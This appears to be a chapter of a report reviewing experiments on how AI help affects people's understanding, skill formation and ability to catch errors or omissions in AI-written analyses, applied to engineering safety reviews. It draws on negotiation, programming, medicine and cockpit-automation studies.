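In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people recruited online to prepare for a negotiation over food aid. Participants represented a fictional charity, Food Without Borders, that wants to feed a refugee camp. A militia commander controls access to the camp and wants guards to run the distribution, with rations for militia families as compensation. The charity's rules forbid giving anything to people linked to the militia. Participants had 15 minutes to work through 15 documents, about 7,000 words of meeting minutes, messages and logistics notes, some of which conflicted.

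The researchers randomly assigned people to four ways of working. The no-AI group had the documents and a notepad, and the chatbot group could also question an AI about the documents. The finished-analysis group had the chatbot too, but began with a complete AI analysis in a framework that professional negotiators use: what each side says it wants and why, where they agree and clash, and what deal might work. The step-by-step group began with an empty version of the same framework. The AI filled it in as they asked questions, so they chose what it analysed.

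Everyone then had 17 minutes to answer ten written questions, such as what the commander would never accept and what could make their proposed deal fail. Coverage is the share of the points in the case that a participant's answers included, averaged over nine of the questions. Two frontline negotiators listed the points, and an AI grader marked the answers after the researchers had checked its marking against the negotiators' own.

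| | No AI | Chatbot | Finished analysis | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Coverage, all questions | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of risks to the deal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Effort of preparing (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

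All three AI groups covered more points than the no-AI group, by 3.65 percentage points on average, and the two groups with the framework covered 2.36 percentage points more than the chatbot group. These gains were modest, and even the best group missed two-thirds of the points. The step-by-step group's lead over the finished-analysis group could be due to chance (p = 0.06). No kind of AI help produced a detectable gain on the question about risks, which most resembles risk analysis. The framework may not have helped there because it had no place for those risks, but the chatbot group did no better without it.

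Participants' sense of ownership fell in every AI group. The researchers measured it by asking participants whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content and whether it reflected their own reasoning. Ownership was lowest in the step-by-step group, but the gap between 5.10 and 5.23 could easily be chance. Directing the analysis did nothing to restore ownership, and people felt about equally in control in all four groups. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the step-by-step group steering the work while the AI wrote most of the content. If so, a manager could choose every question a safety case addresses and still not feel that the answers were theirs.

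Working step by step also felt like less effort than starting from a finished analysis, probably because the finished analysis was one more thing to read.

The information view relies on readers asking questions, but a complete-looking analysis seems to have discouraged people from asking them. In the finished-analysis group, 37% never used the chatbot, although it was on the screen throughout, compared with 9% of the step-by-step group. Of those who did use it, 23% asked for more than one kind of analysis, such as the commander's likely reactions or a comparison of the two sides, compared with 76% in the step-by-step group. Across all the AI groups, only 72 of 2,992 messages asked the AI to check, correct or justify anything. Participants had only fifteen minutes, though, and a manager with a week might ask more.

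The participants were not professionals, and nearly half had no negotiating experience. Of the 1,712 people who entered the study, only 800 finished it and met the inclusion criteria. Completion rates differed between the groups, so the groups may be less alike than random assignment would normally make them.

A bigger limitation is that participants kept their notes, chat histories and AI-written analyses beside them while they answered, so they could score well by copying the right line. Coverage therefore measures what people can do with the document at hand, and is weak evidence of what they would know in a meeting without it. The results by experience suggest that the two may differ considerably. In the no-AI group, people with more negotiating experience covered more of the case, by 2.62 points for each step on a four-step scale. In the AI groups, experience made no detectable difference.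 AI presumably helped novices, but it also meant that the answers no longer showed who knew how to negotiate. Anyone who judges engineers by AI-assisted reports will have the same problem.

### What people know without the document

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two programming tasks using Trio, a code library that none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on ideas they had used a few minutes earlier. The AI group averaged 50% and the hand-coders 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The AI group also finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that could be due to chance.

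The gap was widest on debugging, the ability to tell that code is wrong and why. The hand-coders had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, and the researchers suspect that this is how they learned. Bainbridge likewise argued that plant operators build up knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. A group of two is very weak evidence, and because people chose their own approach, the curious ones may have been better engineers to begin with. Still, this is the best hint in these experiments that someone could come to understand finished work they were given by asking questions about it.

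Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library, but Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understood what they had just made. That is closer to the position of someone who signs a report. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses for a web page. Half worked with an AI agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it, such as what a certain part was for and what would happen if it changed.

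The agent group built better pages but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding them. Reviewing helped somewhat. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. But the students who reviewed file by file had also scored higher on an earlier test of background knowledge, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The students may well have reviewed less thoroughly than a nuclear safety analyst would. On this evidence, though, reviewing work closely gives a person less understanding of it than writing it does.

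Next, the students had to add features to their pages without the agent. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent group had better code to build on. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse. So a better document can make up for weaker understanding, at least on a small change over 20 minutes.

Neither experiment included people who, like most decision makers, had no part in the work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this case with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program by hand and produced another with AI. For a third program, they read only a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program and asked participants to find them.

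| | Wrote it by hand | Produced it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time taken | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked "errors" that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Compared with the code's authors, people who had never seen the code found fewer errors, took twice as long and raised more false alarms. The difference between writing code by hand and producing it with AI was smaller and only just statistically significant.

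The test favors authors, however. For 59% of the errors they found in their own code, participants credited their memory of the original. An engineer who remembers typing 1/200 will notice if it has become 1/2,000, even if they can't explain why the number matters. The researchers also added the errors after the code was written, so authors could compare it with a working version they remembered. People may be much worse at spotting mistakes they made themselves, which are the ones an author would leave in a real risk analysis.

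### Summaries and essays

Outside programming, the tests are weaker. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 people. Typically, participants learned about an everyday subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used AI wrote shorter and more generic advice. Readers, who did not know which source each writer had used, found that advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

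People who read AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than web searchers even when both groups received the same facts, so the difference doesn't seem to be only because web searchers came across more of them. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes this experiment, in which 1,979 people received the facts either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, the AI gave web links alongside its summary, but Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, writes that people who had the summary weren't motivated to dig into the sources. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that citations in a safety document will lead readers back to the evidence.

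But Melumad and Yun inferred depth of knowledge from the advice people wrote and from what they said about their own learning. Someone who has read a good summary may write a short answer because they are less interested, or because they think their friend could ask ChatGPT too. The participants' pay also didn't depend on how good their advice was. The experiments are convincing evidence that people do less with what they read in a summary, but weaker evidence that they understand less.

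*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is the best-known study in this area and also the least reliable. Its 54 participants were divided into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had written without help used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting them, and that some of this persisted when they wrote without help. They called the effect "cognitive debt".

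Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. Some comparisons between essay topics had only two to four essays per group. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they corrected for running so many, and two passages in their paper report opposite directions for the same result about quoting. The critics also doubt that being able to quote a sentence from an essay shows that its writer understood the essay. The original researchers had asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

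These objections are serious, and the brain recordings add little to the case that AI harms understanding. The finding about quoting is more believable but almost trivial, because we would hardly expect people to remember sentences they didn't write. The drop in ownership fits what Ma and colleagues found in a far larger sample.

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI can help people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of AI systems that tailor their help to the learner, with 955 students in total. Students who used these systems knew more afterwards than the control groups, by about half a standard deviation. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from clear harm to a very large benefit, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator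 analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that also found mostly positive effects on learning.

The trials conflict with the programming experiments less than they seem to, because students in the trials used AI to learn, while people in the programming experiments used it to complete a task. Someone reviewing a safety chapter against a deadline is also trying to complete a task. That could change if managers treated questioning the AI as part of the job, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern across controlled experiments, with AI often improving performance on the task at hand while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and with results that depend a good deal on how the interaction is designed.

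### Whether people notice

A manager who wrongly thinks they understand an analysis is in a worse position than one who knows they don't and can ask for help. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, cites earlier work by Fisher, Goddu and Keil that found a similar problem with internet search. Searching led people to overestimate what they knew themselves, because they mistook access to information for knowledge. Adhikari argues that AI should make this worse, since it turns the information into clear, confident prose, and readers may mistake the clarity of an answer for their own understanding. Adhikari has no data for this prediction.

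*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* makes a related argument by comparing AI with calculators. People can safely leave arithmetic to a calculator because the rules are precise and anyone can look them up, but language models take over critical thinking and don't make their sources clear. In risk analysis, this would mean a manager can trust a machine to multiply 1/100 by 1/100 but should worry if the machine also chose to multiply them. In a report for Microsoft, Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025) advise designers to help learners avoid overestimating their progress.

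The experiments support this worry less than one might expect. Balepur and colleagues' students recognised that they understood the agent's code less well, but still preferred the agent. Melumad and Yun's participants said that they had learned less from AI summaries. In Oertel and colleagues' study, 12 of 33 people rated their understanding higher for the code they had written by hand, and only three rated it higher for the AI-assisted code. People with higher ratings also tended to find errors faster. One participant knew that they didn't understand the AI-generated code but chose not to make the effort, and recalled thinking, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

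Some results also suggest misjudgement. The other 18 of those 33 people saw no difference between the two programs, and the most common rating for both was the maximum. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports a trial where students who used ChatGPT said they were more mentally engaged than a control group did, but scored worse on a test. People can also misjudge how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers responded to a signal on the skin while reading code. They responded 11.2% more slowly with AI help, a sign of greater mental load, but did not find the work any harder.

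The people in the programming studies knew from experience what it felt like to write a program, so they could tell that this was different. The illusion may well be stronger for an executive who has never worked through a hazard analysis and has no such experience to compare with. This is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

### Out of the loop

Long before language models, researchers who study pilots and plant operators described the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in taking over a task that they had only been monitoring. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task for drivers. An expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, helped people choose between options. The level of automation ranged from people deciding alone to the system deciding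 everything while they watched. Then the system failed, and people had to continue the task without it.

People who had been watching took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, meaning what people knew about their situation. Those who had relied on full automation noticed the relevant facts about as well as the others but had a poorer understanding of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

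For example, a reviewer might read on page 40 that both leak detectors run off panel B and be able to repeat it the next day, but never connect it with the figure of 1 in 10,000 on page 112, because none of their tasks required it. Asking reviewers what the document contains would not reveal the problem, since they could answer correctly.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how the effect depends on the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better while it worked, but they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness when it failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. This suggests that an AI system that lists everything two detectors share should do less harm than one that concludes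 that the risk is acceptable. AI-written safety documents usually contain both analysis and a conclusion, and a reader in a hurry will go to the conclusion.

The comparison has limits. Operators in these experiments had to react to a failure quickly, whereas a manager who discovers a mistake in a risk analysis can often spend days on it and call in an expert. When an expert system fails, its users know that they now have to think for themselves. Readers of an AI draft get no such signal when a risk figure is wrong, because it looks the same as a correct one.

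### Losing a skill

People who do less of a task may also get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study covered 1,443 unaided colonoscopies across both periods. The doctors were experienced, so they had apparently lost some of their existing skill.

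The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned the doctors or the patients. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out when the study came out that other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In the procedures done with AI, doctors found adenomas about 25% of the time, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Since trials generally find that such systems raise detection, a change in the patients or the workload probably explains at least part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The result justifies a proper trial, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse.

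In the survey of software developers in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named loss of skill as a challenge, and the same share named reduced understanding of AI-generated code. Almost 90% said they always or often verified such code. One developer who had built a project in an unfamiliar technology could check that it behaved correctly but could not check the underlying code. A plant manager who can see that a safety document passed review but can't follow its argument is in much the same position.

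It is harder to measure a failure to learn a skill than the loss of one. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on problems that AI could do for them, and they did worse on supervised tests of retention, an effect that lasted. A company is unlikely to notice the equivalent among its own staff. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, data on AI at work mostly show how well workers use the skills they already have, and show much less about whether newcomers are acquiring them. A safety department could therefore report excellent productivity for years while its youngest engineers never learned to do a hazard analysis.

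### The executive who would never have written it

In nearly all these studies, the people using AI would otherwise have done the work themselves. The students would have written the code, and the doctors would have searched for the adenomas unaided. But supporters of the information view point out that most executives and ministers would never have written the risk analysis themselves.

For decision makers, the fair comparison is between an AI-written report and a human-written one. A good experiment would give plant managers the same analysis in two versions, one written by engineers and one by an AI system, then take the analysis away and ask what a third detector on the same power supply would achieve. None of the experiments above has a group that received the analysis from human colleagues, and Anthropic says its study leaves open whether AI help differs from human help. The closest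 study is *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students Learning*, which compares students learning from AI-written text with students learning from curated texts. But electrodermal activity, the electrical changes in the skin that come with sweating, measures arousal, and a reader can be alert without understanding why a conclusion holds.

There are reasons to expect little difference between reading an AI's analysis and reading a staff paper. Melumad and Yun's results held when the facts were identical, which suggests that the problem is receiving a ready-made summary, and a staff paper is one too. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry that AI will offer people conclusions before they have got their own thoughts in order, and so narrow what they consider. But their evidence is an earlier study in which the premature conclusions came from other people. Readers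 may also be unable to tell AI work from human work. One of Oertel and colleagues' participants said that human-written code was easier to follow, and gave as an example the unfamiliar program in the experiment, which an AI had written.

An executive who used to read the engineers' summary and now reads the AI's has probably lost little understanding directly, and could gain some by asking the AI questions they would never have asked an engineer. The evidence of loss applies much better to the engineers, whose job is changing from writing the analysis to reviewing it. Applying it to them still requires some caution, because Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning something new, and an engineer with 20 years of experience in hazard analysis can understand far more from reading one than a student can. A new recruit is much more like the people in these experiments, so the results lend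 some support to Bainbridge's worry about successors who never did the work themselves.

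## Whether reviewers notice what an AI-written analysis gets wrong or leaves out

An engineer who reviews an AI draft may understand it less well than if they had written it themselves, and still catch most of its mistakes. Psychologists studied how well people check machines long before machines wrote prose, starting with cockpit instruments.

### Missing what the machine misses

*Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for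 another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six with no alert | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. But students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right. Automation bias is therefore a stronger reason to worry about the cases where a good aid fails than to remove the aid.

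On average the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors to people's limited attention, which goes elsewhere when a machine monitors the gauges fairly well. People may also look at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows. This would explain why knowing that an aid is fallible protects people so little. But students with the aid were no better at following the target, so it isn't clear where their spare attention went.

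Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Some had been told that they must check every instruction, and others had also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Only the lesson about errors made a detectable difference, and students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of the remedies, including working with a partner, reduced omission errors.

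This result is discouraging for plant managers who hope to solve the problem by having a second person sign off. But the experiment had only eight crews for each combination of remedies, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The second crew member also had to do multiplication problems, which may fairly approximate the workload of a busy second reviewer.

Someone reviewing a safety document has days, whereas these students had ten seconds before a gauge reset itself, but the extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Correcting a safety document takes a lot of extra effort, because a reviewer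 who disagrees with a paragraph has to find the drawing, write a comment and perhaps defend it at a meeting.

### Numbers that people cannot weigh

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) studied how people use risk scores. Green and Chen built a tool that predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. They trained it on the records of released defendants, using five facts about each, such as age and number of earlier arrests. They built a similar tool for loans. People recruited online then made their own predictions, with the score presented in various ways.

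In Green and Chen's study, almost every way of presenting the tool's score made people's predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own under any condition, and they did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. Their responses to the score also showed racial bias. Their predictions improved because the tool's advice was good on average, but they had little idea when it was bad. Green and Chen had hoped that people would know when to override the tool, which is the usual reason for keeping a person in charge of the decision.

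A better prediction may not lead to a better decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen distinguished between estimating the risk that a defendant will not return to court and weighing that risk against other things, such as the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves a judge's estimate without changing how the judge weighs the risk. Green and Chen tested this assumption with 2,140 people by comparing participants' decisions with and without a score at the same level of perceived risk.

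Seeing a score changed how people weighed risk. In the court cases, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In decisions about government loans for home improvements, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The participants were members of the public, and judges might respond differently, although Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and financial professionals share many of the same biases.

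The result matters for risk analysis because accepting a risk nearly always means weighing it against something else. If an AI-written report quantifies the chance of a gas leak but describes the consequences of shutting a plant that heats a town only in words, the manager may give the leak more weight than they otherwise would. Every number in the report could be right, so a reviewer who looked only for errors might find nothing to correct.

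### Reasons that persuade

Language models also write out reasons, which many people hope will help reviewers spot mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 submissions on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

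With either kind of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. A rationale made no detectable difference when the AI recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, such as a missing requirement. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were no more resistant than other evaluators. Much of risk analysis is subjective in this sense, including whether a pedestrian could get out of the way of a car, which language models judge poorly.

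The researchers' later account, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. Some agreement would have happened anyway. Evaluators who never saw the recommendations matched them 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for those who did, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology vendor Okoone.

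In the 2025 account, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and adding rationales made no further difference. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, rationales made people more likely to reject submissions that an expert panel would have advanced, and less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. "Wrong" means only that the AI disagreed with the panel, since nobody yet knew which ventures would succeed. The two versions differ on whether people who read rationales did better than people with no AI, but in both, adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions.

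Lane and colleagues point out that the model produces its rationale by the same process as its recommendation. The rationale can therefore persuade reviewers without informing them. A model that wrongly recommends rejection will also write reasons for rejection, and they may sound just as good as the reasons it gives when its recommendation is correct.

Suppose a reviewer expects the AI to be right 80% of the time. If it writes convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, then a convincing reason tells the reviewer nothing, and the chance that the answer is right is still 80%. If only 45% of the wrong answers came with convincing reasons, the chance would rise to about 89%:

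(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) ≈ 0.89

The reasons given in an analysis help a reviewer only to the extent that they look worse when the answer is wrong. For example, an AI-written analysis might justify the figure of 1 in 10,000 for the two leak detectors by noting that they come from different makers, are in different rooms and have separate maintenance crews. All of this could be true, and it is the right sort of evidence for independence. But it might lead a reviewer to stop wondering about shared causes, even though both detectors use the same power supply.

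Biswas and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they directly compared kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust*. Seeing either a model's written-out reasoning or an explanation it gave after answering made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

As might be expected, professionals did better than the public in one large study, which showed pictures of skin conditions to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read an explanation, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The explanations often made them more confident in the wrong answer. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI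 assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

The physicians largely resisted the wrong advice. Adding explanations to the AI's answers didn't detectably improve their accuracy, but it made their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. Such well-matched confidence is valuable in a reviewer, who has to decide which pages to query as well as judge their content.

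Other trials with physicians are less reassuring. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave doctors trained in using AI a set of cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received advice containing deliberate errors were about 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses than doctors who received sound advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions without knowing that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of such work, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

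It isn't clear why the physicians in the large study did better. Seeing the skin condition for themselves may have helped, but doctors in some of the other experiments could do that too. A safety engineer's ability to judge an analysis varies from page to page. They can judge a claim about a valve they have worked on for years much as a doctor recognises a familiar rash, but they may be no better than the public at judging a claim about another department's software.

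Knowing about AI is a separate kind of expertise. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to ignore its advice. People who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, following it even when it was wrong, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of reviewers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. But a survey task with nothing at stake is a poor model of signing a safety case.

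### When explanations make checking cheap

Some explanations help, but Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text either by reading the text themselves or by working through the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so, unsurprisingly, people simply accepted the answer.

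Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from checking, and tested this with mazes. When a maze was hard and the explanation highlighted the AI's route, people followed wrong answers less often. The explanation helped in these conditions because people could see whether the route ran through a wall much faster than they could solve the maze.

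Many AI-written safety documents are slow to check. Three pages arguing that a hazard is unlikely may take as long to check as doing the analysis from scratch. A single sentence stating that both detectors are powered from panel B, with the drawing number and the circuit marked, would be much quicker to check. This suggests that reviewers should want less reasoning from the AI and more references they can look up, provided they do look them up.

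The best evidence for longer explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians diagnoses from a language model in several formats. Physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only its standard output, by 7.2% (p = 0.04), and more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, by 9.7%. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The physicians judged prepared cases in a controlled study, and the difference from the standard output was only just significant, but the result still counts against the view that written reasons only persuade. Perhaps a radiologist can check each step against the image, as people checked the highlighted route against the maze. Someone evaluating an untested business idea has nothing similar to check a rationale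 against.

Explanations can also have opposite effects at once. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) had 200 people classify prices with AI advice, and studied cases where someone began with the right answer but switched to the AI's wrong one. Explanations directly made this mistake less common by letting people see how the AI had reached its answer. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both made the mistake more common. An average over all participants could easily hide these opposing effects. This may be one reason the experiments disagree so much, since a small change in the task could change which effect is larger.

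Giving people arguments on both sides looks more promising. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, only explanations that argued both for and against the AI's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A safety document could set out the best case that the detectors are *not* independent next to the case that they are. Asking a model for the case against independence would prompt it to look for shared causes, and a reviewer could check each one.

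But a method that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared three designs: an AI recommendation, an explanation with no recommendation, and a "hypothesis-driven" design that showed the evidence for and against each possible answer. People given only the explanation followed wrong AI judgements less often than those given a recommendation, but they also went against correct ones more often, about 41% of the time compared with 18%. With the hypothesis-driven design, people went against correct judgements 24% of the time and took no longer than with the other designs. A safety reviewer who makes this mistake might delete a real hazard from the analysis because the AI's description of it sounded far-fetched.

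### Hazards that are not on the page

All of these explanations concern something the AI has stated, so they help a reviewer much less with a hazard it has left out.

A reviewer can check a statement by a known procedure, such as looking up a leakage limit in the design document. The work is tedious, but everything that needs checking is in the draft, so the reviewer can tell when they have finished. To notice a gap, such as the reactor protection system missing from GPT-5.2's draft, they need their own idea of what a complete analysis contains, and they can never be sure they have thought of everything.

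Students in Skitka's study followed 65% of the wrong instructions and missed 41% of the unannounced events, so the figures don't show that omissions are more common. The results do suggest that omissions are harder to prevent, because the lesson about the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors. People warned to check instructions can do so each time one appears, but people warned about missing alerts have to watch everything all the time, which is the job the aid was supposed to take over.

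The simulator probably also made omissions easier to notice than they are in a document. When the aid failed to announce an event, the gauge still went into the red, so a student who looked would see it. If a draft leaves out a shared power supply, a reviewer who reads only the draft won't see it. The reviewer would have to look at the plant itself or its drawings.

The newer experiments provide little evidence on whether reviewers notice errors or omissions in an AI-written analysis. Their tasks required a pass-or-fail decision on a submission or a diagnosis for a patient, so the AI always gave people an answer to accept or reject. The closest result is from the negotiation study by Ma and colleagues, in which people with AI help were no better at listing the risks to a deal than people without it. But that study measured how much people covered, not whether they would notice a gap in the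 AI's own analysis.

A firm could run that test itself fairly cheaply. It could take an old hazard analysis in which engineers had found a shared power supply, delete every reference to the supply, and ask reviewers to comment on the result. Mitchell and her co-authors' idea of planting known errors would then cover omissions too, though not hazards that nobody has thought of.

AI can also help find omissions, since reviewers forget things too. A reviewer can ask a second model what could make both detectors fail, then check each item on the list it produces. This replaces part of the search for missing hazards with checking statements, which is easier. But the reviewer may then treat the list as complete and miss hazards that it also leaves out.

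### When the AI is right more often than its reviewer

As models improve, a reviewer's corrections can start to do more harm than good. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 judgements, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer will also change some right ones by mistake. The last column of the table gives the share of right judgements that the reviewer can wrongly change before the review makes the draft less accurate.

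| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong judgements in 1,000 | Corrected by the reviewer | Break-even share of right judgements spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

A fairly imprecise reviewer still improves a draft that is 80% accurate. If the draft is 99% accurate, the same reviewer makes it worse by wrongly changing more than about 6 of the 990 correct judgements. Few people are that precise, and Green and Chen's participants couldn't tell how accurate they or the tool were, so they could not have known whether their changes helped or hurt.

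Medicine may already be close to this point. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, but did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found much the same for diagnosis, whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Skitka's students had similar results decades earlier. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, and students who used it responded correctly to 88.67 on average, so their own judgement added almost nothing to the total score.

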